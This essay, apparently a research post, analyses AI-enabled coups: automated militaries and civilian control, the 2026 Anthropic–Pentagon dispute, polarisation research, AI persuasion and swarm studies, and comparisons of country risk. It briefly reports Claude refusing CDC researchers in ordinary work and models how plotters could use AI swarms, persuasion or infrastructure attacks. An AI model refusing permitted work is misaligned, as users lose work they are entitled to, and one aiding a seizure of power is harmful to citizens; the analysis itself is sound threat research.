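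A coup also involves different tasks from a battle. The soldiers in Seoul had orders to enter a crowded building, tell lawmakers from staff and remove the lawmakers alive. Machines now in use are far from able to do this. Killing people or threatening to kill them is much easier to automate, so a plotter willing to do that would need less advanced technology. Forethought's scenarios mostly assume robots far more capable than today's.

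Officers in the normal chain of command still control most of these systems, but private companies supply the AI. The Pentagon has spread its purchases among several companies, making agreements in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Most armies have fewer options. Ukraine's army has relied heavily on one American company, SpaceX, for satellite communications. Satellite communications are not AI, but this reliance shows how dependent an army at war can become on a foreign supplier.

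An army with several suppliers on a list may still be unable to replace one of them quickly, as the Pentagon learned when it fell out with Anthropic in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for Claude Gov, a version for national security, allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

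In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which could exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its usage restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day, and that proper guardrails for them did not exist.

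The Pentagon's spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. If the Pentagon and Anthropic both meant what they said, they disagreed more about who would decide what the military does than about what it would do. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and by early March the Pentagon had designated the company a risk under two laws.

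The courts split on the two designations. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that one law covers the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", and the other by "any person". In August a district judge in California struck down the designation under the first law as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. The majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.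 United States Department of War*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request in November.

The appeal court's most important finding for civilian control was that, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm, the department reasonably feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The evidence included an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The district court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

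Civilian control depends partly on soldiers' willingness to refuse illegal orders. American law now lets the military exclude an AI supplier partly because its model might refuse, although the court was not considering illegal orders. The department's fear is reasonable, since a model that refuses for a silly reason in the middle of a battle could be disastrous. But if the Pentagon consistently chooses the systems least likely to refuse, it will probably end up with systems that also obey in a constitutional crisis.

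A promise to use AI only lawfully would not help much in such a crisis, because the people giving the orders usually claim to be acting lawfully. Yoon still argues that declaring martial law was not an insurrection. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule against him, but the troops had to decide within hours whether to obey.

Anthropic itself was not much of a safeguard either. Its restrictions were purely contractual, as the district court noted. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly what the department did with Claude. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal may therefore do little more than change which company gets the contract, as follows from Forethought's argument about competing suppliers.

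Replacing Claude nevertheless took months. The president allowed six months, and the department set a deadline of 30 September. According to CNBC reporting reposted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for war or supply chain activities. He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much wider restrictions than the two in the court's account.

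A supplier can have leverage over even the world's richest military for about half a year. That might be enough to obstruct a self-coup if the supplier could see it coming and switch the system off, but Anthropic could do neither with Claude Gov. A supplier that could do both would itself be a threat, because it could also disarm a lawful government.

### What civilian control today can predict

Before December 2024, most observers would have rated civilian control in South Korea as strong, since the army had stayed out of politics for decades. In one sense it was strong, because the soldiers who went to the assembly were obeying an elected civilian president. An army's habit of obeying civilians protects a country from its generals, but a president attempting a self-coup can exploit it. In Seoul, people protected the country by asking questions, moving slowly or stopping at a bridge.

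Automation would weaken some parts of civilian control more than others. An assembly could still vote to end an emergency, and courts could still convict the plotters afterwards. Divided command could survive if the separate commanders each had to approve an automated unit's orders, but it would offer much less protection if the army and the presidential guard ran on the same model. Professional norms and the freedom to refuse would disappear as machines replaced the people who had them, unless developers built some equivalent into the machines and the armed forces agreed to buy it.

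Countries with strong civilian control may be better at setting such conditions before they automate. If so, today's ratings will stay useful for longer than the three-commander example implies. The Pentagon dispute is mixed evidence for this. Two American courts reviewed the executive's actions and one ruled against the government, but they were deciding whether it had treated a supplier lawfully, not what a military AI should do with an illegal order.

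In a state with a disloyal army, automation could reduce the danger from officers, but a junta with automated guards would be harder to remove.

For now, existing civilian control is a good guide to the risk of a coup by officers, because armies still consist mostly of people. It is a weaker guide to the risk of a self-coup, and will become weaker as automation reduces the number of people who can refuse orders. Automation may first remove this check from support systems such as airspace clearance, rather than from weapons. An automated clearance system that accepted a commander's credentials could have let the helicopters into Seoul's airspace some forty minutes sooner, when fewer lawmakers had reached the assembly.

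## Does polarisation open the way to a coup?

Even a plotter with reliable troops benefits if much of the public approves of the takeover or at least stays at home. The last item on callumzc's list is high political polarisation and instability. These are different things, and the evidence linking instability to coups is much better than the evidence on polarisation.

### Measuring polarisation and instability

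Polarisation can mean that voters or parties favour very different policies, or that supporters of different parties dislike one another. Political scientists call this dislike affective polarisation and usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents give a rating from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning neither warm nor cold (Fiorina 2024, *What About Affective Polarization?*). The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* gives the example of someone who rates their own party at 90 and the opposing party at 10, and so has a polarisation score of 80.

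A national average can hide a large bloc of very hostile voters. The average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party is 40 if everyone gives ratings of 70 and 30, but it is also 40 if half the country gives ratings of 90 and 10 while the other half rates both parties equally. American ratings of the opposing party have fallen steadily since the late 1980s, though Fiorina warns that calling the low numbers "hatred" is an interpretation. To compare many countries, V-Dem asks experts how far each society has split into antagonistic camps. This covers places without regular surveys, but an expert who knows that a country had a coup may remember it as more divided than it was.

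Researchers can measure instability by counting events such as riots, assassinations, collapsed governments and disputed elections. They can also use ratings such as the World Bank's index of political stability, which the bank long defined partly by the perceived likelihood that a government would fall by unconstitutional or violent means. An index defined that way will correlate with coups partly because it already includes the risk of one.

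Polarisation and instability can occur separately. American voters grew to dislike each other's parties more during decades of orderly transfers of power. Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022, and the soldiers' main grievance was the army's failure against jihadist insurgents rather than a contest between two mass parties. Gassebner and his colleagues found that political violence remained a predictor of coups across their tests, but political violence is much closer to instability than to polarisation.

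### Why voters forgive their own side

The usual argument for worrying about polarisation is that people who fear the other camp will put up with rule-breaking by their own. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, turned this into a model in which every voter prefers democratic candidates, other things being equal. Take a single policy issue. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the two candidates' positions on it, with *x*₁ the larger, let *α* be the weight voters give the issue and *δ* the weight they give to democracy. The voters who choose the more democratic candidate whichever side he is on are those whose own views lie in a band around the midpoint between the candidates. The width of the band is

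*δ* / *α*(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

If the candidates move twice as far apart, or voters care twice as much about the issue, the band becomes half as wide. It also contains fewer people if voters' views move towards the extremes. So polarisation can weaken public resistance to an undemocratic leader even if nobody values democracy any less.

Graham and Svolik tested the model on a nationally representative sample of 1,691 American voters in August and September 2018. The voters chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature, making 21,604 choices in all. Graham and Svolik randomised each candidate's party, policies, age, profession and other attributes. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as wanting fewer polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or saying the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

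Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's average vote share by 11.7 points, from 50% to 38.3%. A penalty that large would lose almost any election, but many of the random pairings were unlike real contests. In pairings with the usual combinations of party and policy, the penalty was 3.5 points. When respondents' own party ran the undemocratic candidate against a democratic one from the other party, its support fell from 63.1% to 54.8%, so it lost only about 13% of the voters it could otherwise have expected. The penalty was 12.9 points among people who saw little policy difference between the candidates and 3 points among those who strongly preferred one of them.

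The position most like a self-coup was that the governor should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators would not cooperate. Candidates who took this position lost about 10.5 points, one of the smallest penalties in the experiment. Those who wanted to prosecute journalists for accusing the governor of misconduct without naming their sources lost 16.1. Respondents punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs or underpaying tax than for violating democratic principles.

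People give up little by voting against a hypothetical candidate, so Graham and Svolik also looked for a real case. On the eve of a special election in Montana in 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast the next day. Voters crossed party lines to oppose Gianforte only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by 50.2% to 44.1%.

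These results are gloomy, but a 3.5-point penalty would still defeat a candidate heading for a 52–48 victory. A more serious problem with applying them to coups is that voters can punish a leader only at the next election, and after a successful self-coup that election may be unfair or may not happen.

### Is it hatred, or something else?

Scoggins (2022) pooled experiments of this type in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?* and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour, but that the average hides an important subset of contests. Why some voters tolerate such behaviour is more open to dispute. In a candidate-choice experiment in Poland, *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* found that people with weaker liberal norms tolerated violations more readily, while those with a strongly liberal understanding of democracy were more likely to punish candidates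 even from their own party. On that account, some voters do not regard the conduct as undemocratic. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization* suggests that voters stick with an undemocratic candidate partly because they trust his party to restrain him. That trust would probably be misplaced if he had already taken over the party.

Experiments that change people's feelings test the effects of affective polarisation more directly. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood ran five of them with 12,341 people and reversed the equivalent of three decades of growing dislike. They found no evidence that this changed many political outcomes, although it did change general attitudes towards other people. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* (Druckman, Green and Iyengar, 2023), a wide review, found "scant evidence" of a direct link in the United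 States.

The United States may be unusual, however. In an experiment published in 2026, the political scientist Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues asked some respondents in nine democracies to list things they had in common with the political group they liked least. In six countries this warmed feelings towards that group by three to ten points on the feeling thermometer. Support for basic democratic rights then rose in Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden, but changed little in the United States or Italy. Berntzen concludes in the University of Bergen press release that too much polarisation is dangerous. That seems fair for the four countries where support rose, though the experiment measured attitudes after a brief exercise and did not test whether people would resist a president.

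Graham and Svolik's findings and those of Broockman and colleagues could both be right. A voter may tolerate rule-breaking because the other side would raise her taxes or change the abortion law, whether or not she dislikes its supporters. If so, how much people stand to lose from an election is a better guide to whether they will tolerate rule-breaking than thermometer scores are.

### Support for army takeovers

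Most of this research concerns elected politicians. The best surveys on military takeovers come from Afrobarometer, a pan-African polling network. Since its ninth round, in 2021–23, it has asked people whether the armed forces should never intervene in politics or may legitimately take control "when elected leaders abuse power for their own ends" (Journal of Democracy). Across 39 countries, 53% would accept a takeover on those terms (SaharaReporters, 2024).

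Graphic Online's *West Africa can end its rash of military coups* puts acceptance at 51% across 36 countries in the tenth round, in 2024–25. The two-point fall means little because the rounds covered different sets of countries. In the tenth round, 66% disapproved of military rule as a system. Of the 28% who approved, more than half still said democracy was preferable to any other form of government.

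Many people therefore seem to want the army to remove a bad leader and then leave, though recent coup leaders have tended to stay. In Madagascar, the survey took place in late 2024, and the army seized power in October 2025. According to Future Media News, 64% of Malagasy rejected military rule, but 60% thought a takeover legitimate if leaders abused power. Only 20% thought that soldiers should then rule for as long as they deemed necessary. In the Comoros, Afrobarometer (2026) found that half of citizens would accept military intervention against abusive leaders, and that most would want civilian rule back, either at once or gradually.

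Acceptance is a weak predictor of coups, though. Afrobarometer (2025) lists press coverage of record support for an army takeover in South Africa, which has never had a successful coup. Africa in Fact reports that approval of army rule in the ninth round was highest in Mali, at 76%. Soldiers had already taken power there, so the figure may reflect the coup's popularity, caution in front of an interviewer, or both. The question also concerns leaders who abuse power. People can be angry about that without belonging to a hostile political camp, so these surveys show disappointment with governments at least as much as polarisation.

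### Thailand in 2006 and 2014

Thailand has twice had a military coup during a period of political polarisation. Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire, became prime minister in 2001 and won a landslide re-election in 2005 with strong support in the rural north and north-east. Much of the Bangkok middle class and the royalist establishment regarded him as corrupt and thought he was taking over the state. In 2006 rival crowds held street protests for months. The main opposition party boycotted a snap election, which the Constitutional Court then annulled. That September, the army removed Thaksin without bloodshed while he was at the United Nations in New York.

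*Dilemmas of Democratic Consolidation* (Ulfelder, 2010) explains why Thailand's coup surprised political scientists. Thailand had been democratic for fifteen years, power had passed peacefully between parties, the economy had grown well under Thaksin, and few countries so rich had ever lost their democracy. Many citizens apparently welcomed the army as a way out of the deadlock. Some handed flowers to soldiers and posed for photographs beside tanks. A poll taken within days put support above 80%, but the country was under martial law at the time, so the figure may be unreliable.

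The coup did not end the conflict. Thaksin's allies won the next election, and in 2011 his sister Yingluck became prime minister with a parliamentary majority. In late 2013 huge crowds returned to Bangkok's streets to protest against a bill that might have let Thaksin come home with an amnesty. Their leader, the former deputy prime minister Suthep Thaugsuban, wanted an appointed council to reform the country before any more elections. Yingluck called an election for February 2014. The opposition boycotted it, protesters blocked voting in many districts, and the court annulled it, as it had the 2006 election. The army chief, Prayuth Chan-ocha, declared martial law on 20 May and took power two days later, after calling the rival sides together for talks. Many of the protesters cheered. His junta ruled until 2019.

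Thailand was an upper-middle-income country by 2014, but its economy had just shrunk, partly because of the protests. The evidence that a coup can happen amid steady growth therefore comes from the 2006 coup.

In both crises one camp had come to expect defeat in any fair election, which is a much stronger reason to welcome a coup than dislike of the other side. Ulfelder adds that fear can drive parties and officers as well as voters. If they are unsure what their rivals intend, they may strike first to avoid exclusion, even if everyone would have preferred democracy to survive. Annulling the elections also removed the ordinary way to settle who should govern, which created the instability.

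Still, polarisation does not explain why the army was ready to intervene. Thai officers had carried out about a dozen successful coups since 1932, and the palace and the army had their own reasons to want Thaksin's influence gone. The 2006 coup also deepened the division that preceded the 2014 coup, so polarisation was partly a result of coups as well as a possible cause.

### Generals or presidents

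In December 2007, a year after Thaksin fell in Thailand, Kenyan President Mwai Kibaki's government apparently rigged a bitterly contested election to keep out his rival, Raila Odinga. Hundreds of people died in the violence that followed. Kenya's army deployed to restore order but did not try to take power. Kenya, like Thailand, had frightened political camps and a disputed route to office, but there the incumbent, rather than the generals, broke the rules.

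Polarisation may therefore increase the temptation to seize power without determining who attempts it. In countries where soldiers are used to ruling, they are the most likely to try. Elsewhere, an attempt is more likely to come from the elected leader, as it did in South Korea and Brazil, both polarised democracies.

Research on polarisation also deals mostly with incumbents. VoxDev's *Political Polarisation* (2025) concludes that dislike between camps lowers citizens' tolerance for democratic norms and enables executive overreach. Svolik's comparisons in *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020) are with Turkey, Hungary and Venezuela, all cases of backsliding. There is no comparably good evidence that polarisation predicts coups by officers after accounting for a country's income, coup history and the army's political role, and most of the coups in the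 Sahel happened for other reasons. Polarisation looks most relevant to backsliding and self-coups, though the doubts about the American evidence apply there too.

### What persuasive AI adds

By persuading people directly, AI could make them more willing to accept a seizure of power. The best measurements of its persuasiveness come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

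AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised donations by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

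AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a plotter would lose little persuasive power by lying.

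AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. If it faded at a constant rate over ten months, it halved roughly every three and a half months, although opinions often move back faster at first. A plotter would therefore have to run a campaign close to the crisis or keep repeating it. Participants were also volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, which is hard to arrange with millions of people during an emergency. The experiments tested views on policy, which may be much easier to change than views on whether to close parliament.

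### Swarms of false citizens

AI could also be used to make an idea look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and work across platforms with little supervision. Unlike an ordinary bot network, which repeats the same message, a swarm could pose as thousands of unconnected citizens who agree.

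Schroeder and colleagues' prediction most relevant to coups is that AI swarms could spread doubt about election commissions and courts until postponing an election or rejecting a certified result seemed acceptable. They present this as a conditional claim, and nobody has measured the effect. Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. That operation relied on people, so it is an imperfect guide to swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) concluded that the components of such swarms were already emerging, but that nobody had yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use.

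If swarms do work, their effect on officers might matter more than their effect on voters. An officer trying to guess whether a coup will succeed may take apparent public enthusiasm as a sign that it will, and a false impression would need to last only a few hours. However, he could get better evidence than his news feed by looking outside or calling another barracks.

### Two videos, in Gabon and France

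Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, fell seriously ill in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. At New Year the government broadcast an address in which his face and one arm hardly moved. Some of his opponents suggested that the video was a deepfake, meaning a fabrication made with AI. On 7 January 2019 a few soldiers seized the state radio station and said that the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. Security forces ended the attempt within hours. Later forensic tests found no sign of manipulation. Bongo had suffered a stroke, which would explain how he looked.

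AI apparently had no part in making the video, and the soldiers did not need it to be fake, because a visibly sick president was reason enough for their complaint. The more worrying implication is that a genuine video can be dismissed as a fake. During Turkey's attempted coup in 2016, Erdoğan's video call helped convince people that he was free and in command. A president who made the same call today would have more trouble convincing people, particularly those who already distrusted him. Polarisation could make this worse, since members of each camp tend to believe their own side about what is real.

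In December 2025, millions of people watched a fabricated news report on Facebook that said a colonel had overthrown the French government. President Emmanuel Macron said that an African head of state had written to ask him what was happening, and complained that Facebook's owner, Meta, had at first declined to remove the video. It reportedly came from a teenager in Burkina Faso who wanted views. No military unit moved, and anyone in Paris could see that nothing had happened. France is polarised, but its officers had no coup to join because no soldiers were behind the false report.

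### Cause, trigger or symptom

Polarisation is best seen as a contributing cause of self-coups and backsliding. It reduces the number of people who will abandon a leader for breaking the rules, and the leader can usually tell. It is seldom the trigger, because countries stay polarised for decades and this does not explain why a crisis starts when it does. In Thailand, the triggers were annulled elections and paralysed government. Polarisation can also be a symptom of weak institutions. Where courts and officials are too weak to protect whoever loses an election, people have good reason to fear the other side, and calming them would not remove the danger.

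When comparing states, it would help to split callumzc's item into instability and polarisation. Instability deserves weight in every state, because any plotter can use a crisis. Polarisation deserves more weight in states where the likely plotter already holds office, and AI does not obviously change that. A president already has the party, the audience and the official channels through which persuasive AI could reach people in time, while hackers or junior officers would have to build all of these before the crisis began.

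## A failed state and a modernised democracy compared

Three of callumzc's four characteristics are common in fragile states, but the other, concentrated digital infrastructure, is possible only in a state that has digitised. A state that looks vulnerable on the first three will therefore often look safe on this one, so it is hard to say whether a failed state or a modernised democracy is more exposed to an AI-enabled coup.

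The World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025) sorts 197 economies into four groups, from A to D, by how far their governments have digitised. About 85% of low-income economies are in the bottom two groups, and the Central African Republic, Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan are all in group D. The average score of low-income economies fell between 2022 and 2025, and some countries, mostly those in conflict, lost ground on digital payroll and personnel systems. Hackers may now have less to attack in some of these countries than they did a few years ago.

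There are exceptions, though. Group A includes Bangladesh, Tanzania and Uganda as well as Brazil and the United States, while Poland and Romania are in group B. Most governments supplied their own answers, so some may be rated too highly. Still, Uganda has had the same president since 1986, so a digitised state need not be a democracy with strong institutions. Comparing failed states with modernised democracies leaves out some of the more worrying combinations of digitisation and institutional strength.

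### Adding or multiplying

Suppose a panel of experts scores two invented countries from 0 to 1 on each characteristic, where 1 is the most vulnerable.

| | Failed state | Modernised democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state capacity | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Concentrated digital infrastructure | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weak civilian control | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Polarisation and instability | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average of the four | 0.70 | 0.60 |
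| Product of the four | 0.073 | 0.112 |

The failed state has the higher average of its scores, but the democracy has the higher product. An average lets a high score on one characteristic make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for an index like the World Bank's, which averages four components to describe a government's general progress. It makes less sense for the disruption pathway, where plotters have to complete several steps. If there is nothing worth hacking, a disloyal army does not make the hacking step easier.

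Research on conventional coups gives some support for multiplying risk factors rather than adding them. The LSE students distinguish disposition (whether anyone wants to seize power) from opportunity (whether they can). A country with plenty of one but none of the other should have few coups. The students also found that rising poverty and military spending raised the risk more in hybrid regimes than in full democracies or autocracies. A simple sum would miss this because it gives poverty the same weight everywhere.

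However, the product is very sensitive to low scores. If the experts had given the failed state 0.2 for digital infrastructure instead of 0.1, its product would have been 0.146, higher than the democracy's. Nobody can measure infrastructure concentration precisely enough to rely on a difference that small.

Multiplying all four characteristics also assumes that each is necessary, which is not true of many coups. Myanmar's generals did not need to hack anything in 2021, and Thailand's army has seized power during political deadlock without relying on digital weaknesses. It is better to consider each route to power separately and multiply only the characteristics it needs. A conventional coup needs disloyal soldiers and usually a crisis, so the relevant product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the failed state and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for the democracy. The disruption pathway arguably needs all four characteristics,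 which gives 0.073 for the failed state and 0.112 for the democracy.

These products show that which state is more vulnerable depends on what AI is good at. AI that is useful only for hacking would mainly affect the disruption pathway, where the democracy scores higher. AI that also helped officers plan troop movements or imitate a commander's voice would make conventional coups easier too, and the failed state is much more vulnerable to those. The products are not probabilities, so they do not measure how common each kind of coup would be.

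### Three meanings of "more exposed"

One state could be more exposed than another in three senses. It could have a higher total risk, which is the yearly chance of a successful coup of any kind. AI could add more percentage points to that chance. Or AI could multiply that chance by a larger factor, even if it stayed small.

The following numbers are invented. A failed state has an attempt rate of 5% a year and a success rate of 50%, so its yearly risk is 2.5%. AI raises the success rate by a tenth, to 55%. A modernised democracy has an attempt rate of 0.3% a year and a success rate of 20%, so its yearly risk is 0.06%. AI multiplies both rates by either 2 or 2.5.

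| | Failed state | Democracy, rates doubled | Democracy, rates multiplied by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 5%, unchanged | 0.3% to 0.6% | 0.3% to 0.75% |
| Success rate | 50% to 55% | 20% to 40% | 20% to 50% |
| Total yearly risk | 2.5% to 2.75% | 0.06% to 0.24% | 0.06% to 0.375% |
| Added risk | 0.25 points | 0.18 points | 0.315 points |
| Proportional increase | 1.1 times | 4 times | 6.25 times |

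When AI doubles the democracy's rates, the failed state is still ahead on total risk and added risk, and the democracy is ahead only on proportional increase. At 2.5 times, the democracy is ahead on added risk as well. The threshold comes from solving

0.06*m*² − 0.06 = 0.25,

where *m* is the factor by which AI multiplies both rates. The answer is about 2.27, so a modest change in an assumption nobody can check reverses the ranking on added risk.

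The ranking by total risk is much more stable. Even if every coup attempt in the democracy succeeded, attempts there would have to become about nine times as common for its total risk to match the failed state's 2.75%.

The example is also somewhat uneven, because AI raises both the attempt rate and the success rate in the democracy but only the success rate in the failed state. Plotters are more likely to try when they expect to win, so better odds should encourage attempts in both places. If the failed state's attempt rate also rose by a tenth, its yearly risk would be 5.5% × 55%, or about 3.03%, and AI would have added about 0.53 points. Each of the democracy's rates would then have to rise by a factor of about 3.1, rather than 2.3, for AI to add more risk there than in the failed state.

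AI could also stop some coups. Suppose surveillance in the failed state prevented one attempt in five, while the success rate of the rest rose to 55%. The yearly risk would be 4% × 55% = 2.2%, which is lower than before. Some of the successful coups would have failed without AI, so a state can have AI-enabled coups even if AI lowers its overall risk of a coup.

The length of time also affects which state AI puts at greater added risk. With the numbers in the table, AI raises the failed state's chance of at least one successful coup in twenty years from 39.7% to 42.7%, an increase of 3 points. The democracy's chance rises from 1.2% to 4.7% when AI doubles its rates, an increase of 3.5 points. AI adds more risk to the failed state over one year, but less over twenty years, because the failed state was already so likely to have a coup in that time.

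There may also be more modernised democracies than failed states. If there were 20 failed states with the risks in the table and 60 modernised democracies with double their rates in the table, AI would add about one successful coup every twenty years among the failed states and one every nine years among the democracies. AI would add less risk to each democracy than to each failed state, but the next AI-enabled coup would be more likely to happen in a democracy.

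Which meaning matters depends on the decision being made. An aid agency deciding whether its staff in a country are safe needs to know the total risk, since a coup would endanger them equally whether or not the plotters used AI. In the boygirlseating thread, callumzc asked whether a company deciding who gets early access to a powerful model should share it in ways that defend democratic regimes, and worried that this might encourage the company to pick winners in contested ones. callumzc also considered a narrower rule, that the company should avoid decisions that predictably disadvantage the defenders of democratic institutions. Under either rule, the company would need to know how much risk AI adds and how much of that risk early access could remove. Early access would remove little in a state with hardly any software to repair.

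The proportional increase is most useful for deciding whether past experience is still a good guide. A democracy whose risk had quadrupled could no longer rely on decades without a coup as evidence that it was safe. But a large proportional increase can make a tiny risk sound alarming. The LSE students' other measure, which compares a country's score with its own historical average, has a similar weakness, because even a very small rise will look exceptional where the risk has hardly varied.

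### Central African Republic, Brazil and the United States

The Central African Republic, Brazil and the United States are reasonable examples of a fragile state, a modernised mid-tier democracy and a country that builds frontier AI. Public indices cover their governments fairly well, but their armies and political divisions less well. The LSE students, for instance, publish no country scores for military influence. The last two rows of the table below therefore rely on events rather than scores. The table profiles the three countries and is not a forecast.

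| | Central African Republic | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −1.71 (2022) | −0.59 (2022), −0.76 (latest) | 1.10 (latest) |
| UN e-government ranking, 2026 (194 countries) | 194th | 39th | 13th |
| World Bank digital government group, 2025 | D | A | A |
| Soldiers in politics | A former army chief seized power in 2003 | Army and air force commanders refused to join a plot in 2022 | No successful coup |
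| Political division | Armed groups as well as parties | Hostile camps, and rioters in government buildings in 2023 | Hostile parties, and rioters in the Capitol in 2021 |

Government effectiveness is one of the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which the World Bank compiles from 35 sources such as expert assessments and surveys of households and firms. The world average is about zero, and nearly all countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5. The Central African Republic's score comes from HistorySaid's *United States*, a web page that republishes the bank's data. Somalia, Haiti and South Sudan scored lower on the same list, at −2.03, −2.23 and −2.39.

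Brazil's score for 2022 comes from HistorySaid's *Brazil Government Effectiveness 2020s*. The latest scores, from HistorySaid's *G20*, are labelled 2025, although the World Bank's series ends in 2024. The same page shows Saudi Arabia's score rising by a third and South Africa's getting 64% worse in a single step. The measure normally changes slowly, so part of Brazil's decline may come from a change in method.

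The UN index is the average of scores for online services, telecommunications and human capital. El Observador's *Uruguay cayó 24 puestos en dos años* (2026) reports that the Central African Republic came last with 0.0996 out of 1. Búsqueda's *Uruguay dejó de liderar América Latina en gobierno digital* (2026) gives Brazil's position, and The Korea Times' *S. Korea returns to No. 1 in UN e-government survey* (2026) gives the position of the United States, which scored 0.9440.

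A high position on this index does not prove that a country depends heavily on digital services. According to Búsqueda, the UN warns that the index does not fully measure how much people use them. Biometric Update's *Kazakhstan enters UN’s top digital government tier as AI raises the stakes* reports that 77.5% of the services assessed worldwide were at least partly digital but only 27.4% were fully available online. The index also does not measure how concentrated those services are. South Korea ranked first in November 2026, fourteen months after a fire in one building disrupted hundreds of its services.

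In the Central African Republic, conventional force matters much more than software. In 2003 François Bozizé, a former army chief, captured the capital with a rebel force, and in 2013 other rebels overthrew him. UN peacekeepers and Russian and Rwandan troops have since helped protect his elected successor, Faustin-Archange Touadéra. A plotter would have to defeat these forces or persuade them to stand aside, and disabling a government website would do little to achieve either. Shutting down the phone networks might help more, since commanders in the capital use phones. By 2026 it was debatable whether the country still counted as a failed state, because the government and its allies had retaken most large towns since 2021.

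Brazil comes closer to the state callumzc describes. *O Brasil no mapa digital e o desafio de não deixar ninguém* (Sousa and Mendonça, 2026) reports that the country's main government platform, GOV.BR, offers more than 5,000 services and has over 179 million users, equal to more than four-fifths of the population. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gave Brazil 0.81 for its use of shared government platforms, compared with a member average of 0.71. Shared platforms are efficient, but a flaw in a login or data exchange system can affect every service that uses it.

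Brazil's government also scores below the world average for effectiveness. Weak capacity and concentrated infrastructure seldom occur together, but Brazil may have some of both. Whether its capacity is weak depends on the measure, though. The state collects about a third of national income in tax, close to the average for rich countries and far more than a weak state could.

Brazilians also depend on GOV.BR to different degrees. Sousa and Mendonça stress that millions of them have unstable or expensive internet connections, and argue that the government should keep offices and telephone services open. Their concern is inclusion, but offices would also give the government a way to keep working during an attack.

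Elections are perhaps Brazil's most sensitive digital service. A single national court runs electronic voting and adds up the results. In November 2020 a technical fault delayed the results of municipal elections by a few hours, and false claims of fraud spread online. Jair Bolsonaro later spent much of his presidency attacking the voting machines. A longer failure on the night of a close presidential election would give plotters a good opportunity to use the disruption pathway. But each machine also prints its totals, which officials post at the polling station, so parties could add up the results without the central computers.

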